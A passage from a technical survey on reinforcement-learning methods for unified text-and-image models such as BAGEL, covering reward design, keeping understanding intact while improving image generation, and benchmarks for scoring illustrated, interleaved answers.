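Clipping should slow such changes, but with denoising steps it does so unevenly. The sampled steps come from the old bell curve, so moving the curve in any direction makes them less probable on average. Most ratios therefore fall below 1, and few reach the upper limit that should stop a well-scored picture from gaining too much probability. The team used a correction from GRPO-Guard that adds back the average shortfall in the log-ratio and rescales the result, so that one clipping range works for every step.

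The penalty for leaving the reference model has a similar fault. For two bell curves of equal width, the usual KL penalty is

$$D_t = \frac{\Delta}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t} + \frac{\sigma_t\,t}{2(1-t)}\right)^{2}\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

It measures how far the velocity has changed, multiplied by a factor that varies from step to step. With the noise schedule that Huang and colleagues give, $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$, the factor is proportional to $t/(1-t)$. The same change in velocity is penalised 81 times more heavily when the picture makes up 90% of the mixture than when it makes up 10%. The generator can therefore change its early steps, which largely settle the layout and overall colours, with almost no penalty.

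*UniGRPO* removes the factor and penalises the plain squared difference between the velocities:

$$L_{\text{velocity}} = \lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

The team compared the three options. With the usual penalty, the training reward dropped sharply, which suggests that the penalty was already strong. Grid-like artifacts still appeared by step 250, and the team stopped the run. With the velocity penalty, training stayed stable and the images kept realistic textures.

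The evidence for this explanation is reward curves and sample pictures. They support it well, but the early stop leaves open whether a better setting of the usual penalty would have worked. A penalty is also not always necessary. Huang and colleagues set both their text and image penalties to zero, and the BRAID project, described below, also trained without one. Both projects used rewards that covered more than the match with a prompt, which may have left less room for this kind of hacking.

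A developer should generate images from the same few dozen prompts and the same starting noise at regular intervals during training, and compare them side by side. A person can easily see oversaturation and grid patterns, which may not show up in the reward until much later. Measuring average colour saturation is a simple additional check.

### Pictures as steps towards a text answer

Two other projects train BAGEL on longer sequences, in which the model draws a picture partway through to help it write a final answer about an input picture.

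BRAID, the method in *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process*, alternates text and pictures several times before answering. Its questions include jigsaws and searches for small objects in a scene. The final answer earns a reward, and the resulting advantage applies to everything that led to it. Each intermediate picture also gets a process reward from GPT-5.2, which acts as a judge and scores four things:

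- whether the picture carries out the intended operation correctly
- whether it is coherent and free of invented content
- whether it provides useful evidence for the answer
- whether it could mislead someone relying on it

The training procedure normalises each score separately across all pictures in the group, adds the four, and combines the sum with the advantage from the final answer. Text gets only the advantage from the answer. If the model draws a misleading picture but guesses the right answer, the process reward can count against the picture while the text still gets full credit.

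BRAID doesn't use Flow-GRPO's random steps. It relies on a method called DiffusionNFT, which adds noise to the finished picture and asks the network to predict the velocity $u$ that would recover it. The advantage becomes a number $r$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is

$$L = r\,\lVert v^{+} - u\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^{-} - u\rVert^2$$

$$v^{+} = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\,v_\theta, \qquad v^{-} = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\,v_\theta$$

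The first term pulls the new velocity $v_\theta$ towards the picture, and the second pushes it away. At the start of an update, the two cancel exactly if $r$ is 0.5. A good picture has a higher $r$, so the pull is stronger, and a bad one has a lower $r$, so the push is stronger. The developer can therefore generate pictures in the usual deterministic way.

*CLEAR* trains a model to answer questions about pictures damaged by blur, noise or compression. Before answering, the model decides whether to draw a restored version. GRPO trains that decision like any other token. The restored picture goes back into the sequence in compressed form, without being converted to pixels.

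The reward is weighted 75% on a correct answer, 10% on valid format and 15% on the decision whether to draw. For that decision, the model gets a bonus if it draws and then answers correctly, a penalty if it skips drawing and answers wrongly, and zero in the other two cases. After training, the model drew a picture for 5.2% of mildly damaged inputs, 12.2% of moderately damaged ones and 36.4% of badly damaged ones.

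The two projects ran similar comparisons. Each score below is an average over several benchmarks, and the benchmarks differ between the columns.

| Training | BRAID: spatial and visual questions | CLEAR: badly damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original BAGEL | 59.46 | 59.57 |
| Supervised tuning | 61.99 | 63.04 |
| Then reinforcement learning on text only | 62.10 | 63.52 |
| Then reinforcement learning on text and pictures | 65.19 | 64.97 |

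Reinforcement learning added little in either project when it trained only text generation. Most of the gain appeared when it also trained image generation, which is the strongest evidence so far for using rewards on text answers to train both.

Removing the process reward from BRAID lowered the average score to 62.68, almost as large a drop as not training image generation at all, so rewarding only the final answer taught the model little about drawing. BRAID's largest improvements over the original BAGEL were on SAT, a spatial reasoning test, from 44.67 to 58.67, and on V\*Bench, which tests perception of small details, from 57.59 to 68.35.

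BRAID's results also depended heavily on the training setup. The team normally collected 64 answers and updated the model on 32 at a time. Using all 64 in one update lowered the average to 61.93, slightly below supervised tuning. Keeping the reinforcement-learning data entirely separate from the supervised data lowered it to 62.63. Both drops are as large as the one from removing the process reward, so repeated runs are needed before crediting a gain to one component. The judge, GPT-5.2, is also a far stronger model than BAGEL, so some of the improvement may come from learning from the judge.

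Rewarding only correct answers raised *CLEAR*'s score on badly damaged pictures from 63.04 to 64.18. Adding the format and decision rewards raised it to 64.97. Three test runs of the finished model ranged from 64.72 to 65.19, so the extra 0.79 is larger than the variation between test runs, although another round of training might give a different figure. To check that the drawings themselves helped, *CLEAR* replaced each one with the compressed form of the damaged input, and the score fell to 62.06.

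The decision reward would need changing before a developer could use it for ordinary requests, because it never rewards leaving a picture out. If a user asks how long to rest a steak, a correct sentence with a needless picture would earn the bonus, but the same sentence alone would not. A small penalty for each picture, or a bonus for correct answers without one, would offset this.

In both projects, the picture is only a means to the final answer. No experiment here trains a flow-matching model on text and pictures that both matter to the reader.

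### Turning a prompt into questions

Process rewards locate a fault in the sequence. Huang and colleagues address scores that are too coarse to reflect the fault at all. They asked Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B to rate two pictures for a prompt in which a tree partly hides a bench. Both scored 0.848, although only one showed this correctly. When they instead asked whether the tree partly hid the bench and measured the probability of "Yes", the faulty picture scored 0.592 and the correct one 0.914.

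Their method, AlphaGRPO, builds its reward from such questions. Before training, a language model turns each prompt into questions about content, such as the objects and their positions, and questions about quality, such as texture and complete shapes. It has to make each question visible in the picture, so "is the coffee hot?" becomes a question about steam. During training, Qwen3-VL answers each one, and its score is

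$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The reward is the square root of the product of the average content score and the average quality score. A picture with a content score of 0.9 and a quality score of 0.4 gets 0.6, slightly less than the plain average of 0.65, so good content can't fully make up for poor quality.

The team trained BAGEL with this reward and with three alternatives. TIIF-Bench tests how well pictures follow instructions, with short and long versions of its prompts.

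| Reward | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.2 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| HPSv3 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 79.2 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| One overall score from Qwen3-VL | 79.1 | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Questions answered by Qwen3-VL | 78.9 | 79.5 | 85.1 |

Every reward helped with short prompts, but only the question-based reward also improved the other two scores. Qwen3-VL supplied both of the last two rewards, so the difference between them comes from how the team asked for the judgment. A developer who already uses a general model as a judge could easily make this change.

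The overall benefit is smaller than the gains on short prompts suggest. The training prompts follow TIIF-Bench's list of task types, so the model had already trained on the kinds of task that benchmark tests. For the main version of the model, the GenEval score rose only from 84.0 to 84.2, and at a higher resolution it fell from 86.6 to 86.1. The score on GEdit, a test of image editing, rose from 6.52 to 7.08, although the training included no editing requests.

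That main version learns to correct its own pictures. BAGEL tends to miss mistakes in a picture when asked whether there are any, but finds them when told that they exist. The team therefore gives the model the worst picture in each group, tells it to look for errors, and rewards the corrected version. Under GRPO, a correction that makes the picture worse can still get a positive advantage if the other corrections in its group are even worse. To prevent this, the team gives the lowest reward in the group to any correction that doesn't improve on the original picture. This raised the score for long TIIF-Bench prompts from 77.8 to 79.5.

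The tuned model improved more from revising its pictures at test time than from the training itself. Revision raised its score on short TIIF-Bench prompts from 79.1 to 83.9 and its GenEval score from 84.2 to 88.2. The main comparison doesn't include untrained BAGEL with the same revisions, so part of that gain may come from having a second attempt.

The scores from all the questions are still combined into one reward, which gives one advantage. For an interleaved recipe, a developer could instead score each picture's questions separately and use those scores as process rewards. A low score on the question about florets would then make only the fourth picture less likely.

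### Rewarding only the pictures

Many developers avoid the problem of shared credit by training only the image side. *Lance* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a unified model for text, images and video with 3 billion active parameters. The model's last training stage applies GRPO to 20,000 image prompts that emphasise lettering. PaddleOCR, a text-recognition program, reads each picture, and the reward measures how well the lettering matches the prompt. The stage lasted 800 steps and used about 0.5 billion tokens, compared with 72 billion for supervised tuning.

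A reward like this takes little compute, and a generator can't easily satisfy it with attractive pictures alone. But it is very narrow. In the steak recipe, it would catch a misspelt label on a spice jar but not a whole head of broccoli where the text asks for florets. The finished model scores 0.90 on GenEval, the same as the best result in *UniGRPO*, but that score reflects all of Lance's training stages, so it is hard to tell how much this one contributed.

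When separate networks produce text and images, a developer can easily reward pictures and update only the image generator. *JoyAI-Image* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) connects a language model with 8 billion parameters to an image generator with 16 billion. The generator receives the language model's final internal state, and the team trained the language model first. Updating only the generator, however, gives up the kind of improvement that made text-only GRPO useful in *UniGRPO*.

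### Training a critic instead of the generator

*InterleaveThinker* leaves the image generator frozen and trains the models that direct it. A planner reads the request and writes all the steps in advance, with a prompt for each picture. The generator makes one picture at a time, and a critic compares it with the plan. If the critic rejects a picture, it rewrites the prompt and the generator tries again. Each step allows up to five attempts, so an answer with six pictures could take 30 calls to the generator.

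For that reason, the team applies GRPO only to single decisions by the critic. One reward measures whether the critic judged the picture correctly. The other, weighted four times as heavily, measures how much the score from Gemini 2.5 Pro rises after the critic rewrites the prompt. The planner had only supervised tuning, because a reward at the end of so many calls would be too rare and too vague to guide it. Training both the planner and the critic took about 50 hours on eight H800 GPUs.

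With FLUX.2-klein as the generator, the system scored 66.3 on UEval, a benchmark for answers that combine text and pictures. Emu3.5 scored 49.1, and Google's Nano Banana scored 66.0. The system's lead over Emu3.5 comes mostly from textbook, diagram and paper questions. It scored slightly lower than Emu3.5 on questions about everyday life, technology and exercise, which are probably closer to a recipe.

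Reinforcement learning accounts for a small part of the gain. The score was 48.1 with an untrained planner and critic. Supervised tuning of both raised it to 64.5, and reinforcement learning with GRPO added the last 1.8 points. GRPO raised the picture score from 70.4 to 74.0 and left the text score at 58.6. Allowing more than one attempt per step raised the picture score by more than GRPO did, since it was only 61.8 with a single attempt.

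The same system also improved single pictures that require reasoning. It raised FLUX.2-klein's score on WISE from 0.47 to 0.73, and its score on RISE, a test of edits that require reasoning, from 13.3 to 28.9. These gains don't require access to the generator's weights, but the generator still can't draw anything it never learned.

The team argues that if every step succeeds, the whole answer will too. That holds only if a good answer is just a series of good steps. The generator receives the previous picture but none before it, and the critic compares only neighbouring pictures. Small changes to the cut of steak could therefore pass every check and still add up by the sixth picture. The planner also writes its text before any picture exists, so it can't adjust an instruction to fit the generated pictures.

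## Improving generation without losing understanding

A unified model uses some or all of the same weights to interpret and generate images, so training it to draw better can make it worse at interpreting photographs. The two skills are often uneven even before such training. Xie, Darrell and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models*, describe a model that recognises yellow broccoli in a photograph but draws green broccoli when asked for yellow. They attribute this to training captions, which rarely mention broccoli's colour. *GIR-Bench* (2025) describes the same gap in tasks that need reasoning, where models often have the knowledge a picture requires but fail to use it when drawing.

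A model that illustrates recipes may detect that its fourth picture shows a whole head of broccoli instead of florets, yet still be unable to draw florets. A developer can use the model's ability to detect such mistakes to train its drawing, provided the training doesn't damage that ability.

### Measured losses and gains

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding vs. Generation*, found that fine-tuning a model on only understanding or only generation made it worse at the other, while simply mixing the two kinds of data brought negligible gains. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) found that unified models often score lower on understanding than the vision-language models they were built from, and attributes the loss to the shared weights. But the unified models were also trained differently, so the comparison can't establish that shared weights are the cause.

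How much image generation suffers when a model is trained on understanding seems to depend on how much of the model the two skills share. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) trained four models on seven understanding tasks in a row, then had them generate images from 100 detailed prompts. Chameleon, which shares all its weights between the two skills, began to simplify or leave out objects, lighting and spatial relations. Omni-Diffusion, which also shares all its weights, lost 2.6 points on an automatic quality score out of 100. Janus-Pro and BAGEL, which separate the two skills more, changed by no more than 0.2 points on any measure.

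In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to teach Janus-Pro-7B things it did badly, including Welsh. A single run cut the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) on unseen Welsh text by 76%. Abilities they had not trained did not get worse on four public benchmarks or in ordinary English. After chaining three runs, they warn that one run without such losses doesn't guarantee the same for the next. The Welsh training also barely improved image generation, closing only 3% of the gap between English and Welsh prompts.

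Training can also improve both skills. *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) reports that models understand better after being trained to generate depth maps and object outlines as well as ordinary pictures. *ReasonUni* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest gains. Its model, X-Omni, receives a picture and an editing instruction, such as placing a seltzer tablet in a glass of water. It describes the result in words, then draws the edited picture from that description alone, so a poor description spoils the picture.

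For each request, the model writes several descriptions and draws several pictures from each. The reward measures how closely a picture resembles a real target image. A description's advantage depends on the average reward of its pictures, while each picture is compared only with others drawn from the same description. This separates credit for the text from credit for the drawing. Applied to a version of X-Omni already trained with reinforcement learning, the method raised the score on GenEval++, a harder version of GenEval with more objects per prompt, from 40.0 to 46.8. Scores on all 12 understanding tests rose by 0.1 to 2.7 points. The smallest gains could be noise, but gains on all 12 tests are unlikely to be chance alone.

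### Four remedies compared

Four other methods use a model's understanding to improve its pictures. Xie and colleagues rebuild pictures from the model's understanding features, and Ye and colleagues train the model to inspect and redraw its pictures. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model score its own pictures. *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (Zhou, Gan and Wang, 2026) trains understanding and generation on hard problems that each produces for the other. The scores below are all out of 100.

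| Method | Base model | Training data | Source of the training signal | Generation | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction alignment | Harmon, 1.5 billion parameters | 240,000 pictures and a set of questions about images | The original picture | GenEval: 72.9 to 85.7 | MMMU: 34.7 to 35.7 |
| R3 | BAGEL | Prompts built from GenEval++ templates | Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | GenEval++: 37.1 to 68.9 | Questions about generated pictures: 86.5 to 89.6 |
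| GvU | X-Omni | 50,000 prompts without pictures | The model itself | GenEval: 68 to 81 | MMBench: 73.9 to 73.5 |
| MATE | Janus-Pro-1B | 5,000 pictures and 5,000 texts | UnifiedReward | GenEval: 74.4 to 76.8 | Average of nine tests: 56.9 to 57.6 |

The rows don't rank the methods, because the base models and tests differ.

### Reconstruction alignment

A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. Reconstruction alignment replaces it with the numerical features that the model's understanding encoder extracts, which record layout, colour and texture. Training has three steps:

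1. The understanding encoder turns a picture into features.
2. The model receives those features with an instruction such as "Describe the image in detail."
3. Instead of writing a caption, the model has to produce the original picture, and the usual image loss measures the error.

The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{rebuild}} + \lambda L_{\text{answer}}$$

where $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the ordinary loss on questions about images. Xie and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for models that share weights between the two skills, so that understanding keeps getting practice. For models with separate understanding weights, such as BAGEL, they set it to 0 and freeze those weights. After training, the model takes ordinary text prompts again.

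Harmon, which fills in masked parts of a picture, improved most at placing objects, from 44.9 to 75.7 on that part of GenEval. Counting rose only from 68.7 to 71.4. Understanding stayed roughly level, with a gain of 1.0 on MMMU and a loss of 0.4 on GQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes. BAGEL's GenEval score rose from 78.8 to 82.4 after 27 GPU-hours on 10,000 pictures, and its editing scores rose too. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LatentUMM*, also applied the method to BAGEL and found understanding almost unchanged, with MMMU at 52.3 compared with 51.9 before. (Their overall score of 51.6 for it on MathVista must be a misprint, because both parts of that test are above 64.)

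A control run supports the explanation about captions. Supervised tuning of Harmon on the same pictures with captions reached only 74.8 on GenEval, and longer captions didn't help. With another set of training pictures, supervised tuning reached 85.0, but about 7,000 of the set's prompts were near copies of GenEval's templates. Without those examples the score fell to 80.9, while reconstruction alignment lost less than half a point. The two methods worked best together, scoring 89.0 with supervised tuning first and 85.9 in the reverse order.

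The method fails if the model can copy from its input features. One version of Show-o uses the same kind of image tokens for understanding and generation. At 512 by 512 pixels, its reconstruction loss fell almost to zero because it was copying tokens from the input, and its GenEval score dropped from 68.7 to 66.6. Shrinking the input image to 256 by 256 pixels stopped the copying and raised the score to 70.6. A sudden collapse in the reconstruction loss is therefore a reason to stop the run.

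### R3: draw, inspect and redraw

R3 stands for reason, reflect and refine. The model expands the user's prompt into a plan and draws a first picture. It then compares the picture with the prompt and either writes an editing instruction or declares that no further edit is needed. After writing an instruction, it carries out the edit and inspects the result again.

Ye and colleagues train the stages separately, because training on the whole sequence at once reached a much lower reward. BAGEL generates 16 pictures for each of 16 prompts, and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, a much larger outside model, scores each from 0 to 1. From these 256 pictures, the training procedure picks 16 with varied scores, about a fifth of them perfect, as starting points for inspection. The reward for a correction is the new score minus the old one. If the picture was already perfect, the model earns a reward only for stopping.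 GRPO trains text generation, and Flow-GRPO trains image generation using random steps.

Part of the improvement comes from having more attempts. Without the training, BAGEL still rises from 37.1 to 43.9 on GenEval++ when it can plan and redraw, so the training accounts for the remaining 25 points. The first picture takes 20 to 25 seconds and each further round adds 25 to 35 seconds, although 45% of prompts need no correction.

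Inspection accounts for nearly all the gain in understanding. Training the planning stage alone raised accuracy on questions about generated pictures by only 0.2 points, compared with 3.2 for the full method. But these questions cover the same colours, counts and positions as the training prompts. When the team trained on counting alone, the model's score for judging counts rose from 62.7 to 71.3, while its score for judging colours stayed at 60.6. The paper reports no tests of general understanding, so R3 shows that a model can get better at inspecting images for the faults it was trained on, but not whether it still understands ordinary photographs as well as before.

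### GvU: the prompt's probability as a reward

GvU gives the picture back to the model and measures how probable the original prompt is as a description of it. If the prompt $T$ has $L$ tokens and the picture is $I$, the reward is

$$R(T,I) = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_\theta(T_j \mid I, T_{<j})\right)^{1/L}$$

The reward is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps long prompts from scoring lower merely because they are long. If a prompt has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, the reward is 0.5. If the prompt asks for yellow broccoli but the picture shows green broccoli, and the probability of "yellow" falls to 0.02, the reward drops to about 0.22, so one wrong detail has a large effect.

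Pan and colleagues use this reward in GRPO and call it token-level, but the term applies only to how the model processes the prompt. They combine the probabilities into one number, and every token in an image gets the same advantage.

The GenEval++ score also rose, from 28.2 to 40.4, although its plain counting category fell from 50 to 40. The effect on understanding is less favourable than the paper suggests. Scores fell on five of six standard tests, with the largest drop, 0.7 points, on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. The paper's evidence for better understanding is MMT-Bench, a broad test on which the overall score rose from 49.76 to 49.92. Five selected subtasks gained between 1.4 and 5.1 points, so the rest can hardly have improved.

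GvU helped most when the model was much better at understanding images than at generating them. An earlier version of X-Omni had slightly better understanding but a GenEval score of only 21, and GvU raised the score to about 50.

### MATE: each skill challenges the other

MATE looks for the inputs that a model handles worst. Starting from a picture, one round works as follows:

1. The model writes four descriptions of the picture.
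2. UnifiedReward discards descriptions that don't match it.
3. The model draws eight pictures from each remaining description.
4. UnifiedReward scores them, with a small bonus for resembling the original picture.
5. The description with the lowest average score becomes the training example, and GRPO learns from its eight pictures.

The same procedure runs in reverse to train understanding. The model draws pictures from a text and then tries to describe them. The hardest pictures and descriptions become the starting points for the next pass through the data. Without the check in step 2, a description could be hard to draw simply because it was wrong.

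Zhou and colleagues found gains on eight of the nine understanding tests and a loss of 0.1 on POPE. They also reran two earlier self-training methods on the same base model. UniRL raised GenEval to 75.2 but lowered average understanding from 56.9 to 55.7. SUDER slightly lowered both, GenEval to 74.3 and average understanding to 56.3.

The contest between the skills explains less than half of MATE's benefit for image generation. The full method raised the average of two generation tests from 78.3 to 80.3. A version that kept the original inputs and chose the easiest valid candidate reached 79.5, with equally good understanding. Removing the validity check lowered the average to 79.3. Each result comes from one training run, as the team points out, so differences this small are only suggestive. Much of the gain may come from ordinary reinforcement learning with a competent outside scorer.

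### Can a model judge its own pictures?

Self-reward, in which a model scores its own output, needs no human labels and no second large model during training. *Read It Back* (2026) adds that the model's own understanding may be better suited to judging the kind of pictures it makes than an outside judge's, even if the outside judge is stronger overall. GvU's results show that self-reward can work, since X-Omni improved on GenEval, which uses object detectors that are independent of the model's own scores.

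However, a model that misreads a picture will reward the mistake. Suppose a prompt asks for broccoli florets, and four of eight pictures show florets while the rest show whole heads. A model that mistakes the heads for florets gives all eight nearly the same reward, and GRPO magnifies the small differences. If the model gives whole heads slightly higher rewards, training makes them more common. Self-reward can fix errors the model recognises, such as yellow broccoli, but not those it can't detect.

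R3's tests suggest how common such faults are. When untrained BAGEL judged whether generated pictures matched their prompts, it agreed with checked reference judgments only 60.6% of the time, and 45.4% for prompts that combined colours and counts. It scored 86.5% on narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were exactly five cats. A developer who uses self-reward should therefore ask about one detail at a time, as AlphaGRPO does with its outside judge. Even R3's trained model misses errors. In one published example, it added the missing words to a tennis ball, misspelt one and stopped without correcting it.

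Another problem is that the judge changes during training. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) points out that if the generator and judge share weights, each update that changes the pictures can also change the scoring. A rising reward may then mean better pictures or a more lenient judge. Some methods avoid this by freezing the judge or by storing its scores before training. Reconstruction alignment avoids it by using a real picture as the target, so if the model mistakes a pink banana for a shoe and draws a shoe, the loss goes up.

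None of the four projects cleanly compares self-reward with an outside reward. The closest is the rerun of SUDER, whose published method scores each output by the model's own probabilities. SUDER did worse than MATE on both skills, but the training inputs also differed. The paper also says that all its methods shared the same scoring functions, so it is unclear whether SUDER kept its own reward. HermesFlow, which also let a model judge its own pictures, improved generation without harming understanding, but it was not compared with a run that used an outside judge.

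Multimodal RewardBench 2 showed that outside judges make mistakes too. But they stay fixed, so a developer can measure their errors once and correct for them. Self-reward is safest when a frozen copy of the model answers narrow questions and people or an outside judge check a sample of its scores throughout training.

### What to test before and after each stage

The developer should test the starting model, then repeat the same tests with the same settings after every tuning stage. A workable set covers three groups:

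| Skill | Tests | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | MMMU or MMBench, POPE, DocVQA, counting questions | Weaker reasoning about images, invented objects, poorer reading of small text, miscounting |
| Generation | GenEval, DPG-Bench, WISE, an editing test | Missing objects, ignored details, unused knowledge, unwanted changes to an input picture |
| Text only | MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval | Lost general knowledge, weaker arithmetic, poorer instruction-following |

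Text-only tests are easy to forget, and none of the main results for the four methods includes one. A recipe model still has to handle text-only tasks, such as converting quantities and following a request for a vegetarian version. The developer should add a few hundred ordinary requests from the intended use, because public benchmarks may miss a change in tone or length.

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) offers another useful test, in which the model answers the same question both in text and as an image. If only the text answer is correct, the model has the knowledge, but its image generation needs improvement. If both answers are wrong, self-reward is unlikely to correct the error.

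A drop has to be larger than the test's noise before it means anything. Suppose $b$ answers changed from right to wrong after tuning and $c$ changed from wrong to right. The loss is probably real if

$$b - c > 2\sqrt{b+c}$$

After tuning on InterSyn, BAGEL's score on MMMU fell by 2.5 points, or about 23 of the test's 900 questions. That loss exceeds the limit if 100 answers changed in all (a limit of 20), but not if 200 changed (a limit of 28). Luo and colleagues report that BAGEL fell from 65.9 to 60.7 on MM-Vet after UniGame, a method that trains understanding on deliberately disturbed inputs. MM-Vet has only 218 questions, and most of the other scores rose or hardly moved, so the developer should repeat a test this small before acting on the result. For generation, making several pictures per prompt reduces the noise. Xie and colleagues used 12 random seeds for their main comparisons.

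Deciding how large a real loss should stop a run takes judgment, but a reasonable starting rule is to stop if the average for any of the three groups falls by more than 1 point, or if any single test falls by more than 2. Under this rule, GvU's small dips would not stop a run, but UniRL's average loss of 1.2 points would. A product that reads medicine labels would need a stricter limit on losses in document reading.

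The limits should apply to each stage and to the total drop in scores since before the first stage. Three stages that each lower a score by 0.8 points would each pass, but together they would lower it by 2.4. When a run exceeds a limit, the developer can return to the last good checkpoint and add understanding or text examples to the mixture, freeze the understanding weights if the design allows it, or strengthen the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

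## Measuring the quality of text-and-image answers

A tuned model can keep all its old skills, draw better single pictures and still write recipes whose pictures contradict the steps. To detect this, developers have to evaluate whole answers, which requires five decisions in this order: which tasks to test, which qualities to score, who or what does the scoring, how to check the scorer against people, and how to report the uncertainty. Developers have to decide what a scorer will judge before they validate it, because one that reliably counts objects in a picture may be useless for judging whether a guide is easy to follow.

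### Choosing the tasks

Test requests should resemble the ones that users will send. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (Ge, Luo and colleagues, 2025) took its requests from social media, where people had posted what they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator to draw. Language models filtered the posts and reconstructed each request from the post and its replies, and the researchers then inspected a sample by hand. The test, called ECHO, has 848 requests for pictures from text and 710 that start from an input picture. Some ask for things that earlier tests had missed, such as redoing a product label in another language or drawing a receipt with a given total. On the requests with an input picture, the relative gap between the GPT-4o generator and another model, BAGEL, was 3.2 times as large as on an older editing test, whose simple instructions many models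 could already follow.

The posts also show which faults people notice. Common complaints were faces that changed identity, colours that drifted, misspelt lettering and the wrong style, all of which are worth considering as qualities to score. But people post unusual requests to impress each other, so a test built from these posts probably contains too few ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe. A developer whose product already has users can sample their requests instead, with permission.

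The test requests also need a different source from the tuning data. Overlap between the two exaggerated the gains from InterSyn and AlphaGRPO.

### Why separate scores miss contradictions

If one scorer evaluates only the text of each answer and another only the pictures, adding their scores doesn't measure whether the text and pictures match. Suppose the pictures in 100 good recipes were shuffled, so that the steak recipe got pictures of a lemon tart. Each text and picture would keep its score, so the average would stay the same, even though none of the recipes would still be usable. Making either scorer more accurate would not help, because neither evaluates the text and pictures together.

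Comparing each picture with the passage beside it would catch the lemon tart mismatch, but not contradictions between two pictures or two steps. A complete evaluation also has to compare pictures with each other, passages with each other, and the whole answer with the request.

Older automatic measures agree poorly with people's ratings of text-and-image answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested several in *Holistic Evaluation for Interleaved Text-and-Image Generation*. CLIP's score for how well text and pictures match had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with people's scores for the same quality. (A rank correlation of 1 means two sets of scores put the answers in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.) Measures of how closely generated pictures resemble those in a reference answer did worse, with correlations of 0.02 and 0.08 with people's ratings of picture quality. A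 reference is a poor standard for open-ended requests because two good recipes, for example, can look quite different.

### The main tests of interleaved answers

Liu and colleagues built InterleavedBench, the test that Nie and colleagues used for their GRPO-tuned model. Its 815 requests include how-to guides, stories, reports and marketing material. Some requests supply the first part of an illustrated document and ask for the rest, and others consist only of text. GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 5 on five dimensions:

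- text quality
- perceptual quality, meaning how natural and free of defects the pictures are
- coherence between pictures
- coherence between text and pictures
- helpfulness

A score of 0 means that the answer has no text or no pictures. The test doesn't score the number of pictures separately, but the other scores partly reflect it. When GPT-4o wrote answers and DALL-E 3 illustrated them, answers with the same number of steps as the reference averaged 3.5. Answers with more steps averaged 2.6, often because pictures repeated each other, and answers with fewer steps averaged 1.5.

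*MMIE* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2024) is much larger, with 20,103 questions drawn from four existing datasets. About 57% ask for the next steps of a how-to guide, 25% ask for the continuation of a picture story, and 18% need reasoning about mathematics or several images. The team trained its own scorer instead of prompting a commercial model to judge answers. People marked 800 answers from four models against a six-level rubric, and the team fine-tuned InternVL-2-4B, a small vision-language model, to reproduce the marks.

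The paper's own check on 200 new answers gives little support for its claim that this scorer is reliable and comparable to human evaluation. The correlation between the scorer's marks and people's was 0.113, with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.25, so it could be zero. GPT-4o did worse, at 0.042. The paper also reports a cosine similarity of 0.873, but cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers, and a scorer that gave every answer the same mark could do about as well. Averaging over thousands of questions reduces the random error in a model's total, but it cannot make the scorer measure what people care about.

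*Interleaved Scene Graphs for Interleaved Text-and-Image Generation Assessment* (2024) introduces ISG-Bench, with 1,150 requests in eight kinds of task. Its method represents the required content as a graph that links passages, pictures and the things they should show, and draws questions from the graph at four levels. For the steak recipe, a structural question would be whether a picture follows each step. A question about blocks, meaning passages and whole pictures, would be whether the second picture illustrates the second step, and one about a single picture would be whether it contains florets. A holistic question covers the whole answer. A low score at only one level narrows down what went wrong.

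OpenING's pairwise choices, described earlier, avoid the need to define what a score of 3 out of 5 means, but they show only how a model compares with the other models in the test.

Recent scores on these older tests are rare. On InterleavedBench, the VILA-U model that Nie and colleagues tuned got its lowest score for text quality (2.86) and its highest for perceptual quality (3.58). They compared it only with other models that generate their own images. GPT-4o with a separate image generator had already scored higher in 2024, with 65.47 on MMIE and 4.13 on InterleavedBench, against the tuned model's 59.50 and 3.13. Newer systems have scores on newer tests instead, such as UEval and IntReal, described earlier.

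### One guide scored in three ways

For example, a guide might have three illustrated steps. The first step is to season the steak, and its picture shows the steak next to a head of broccoli. The second is to cut the broccoli into florets, but its picture shows the head still whole. The third is to grill everything, and its picture shows the steak and florets on the grill. The scores below are made up, but a careful judge could plausibly give them.

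A guide with perfect pictures and clumsy sentences might get an overall rating of 4 out of 5. From that rating, the developer learns only that something is slightly wrong.

On InterleavedBench's five dimensions, the guide might get 5 for text quality, 5 for perceptual quality, 4 for coherence between pictures, 3 for coherence between text and pictures, and 4 for helpfulness. The 3 shows that the text and pictures don't fully match, but not which picture is at fault. The average is 4.2, so a developer who looked only at averages would again think the guide was nearly perfect.

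A checklist asks the same few questions about every step.

| Question | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the instruction correct? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the picture show what the instruction describes? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the picture follow from the one before it? | Not applicable | Yes | No |
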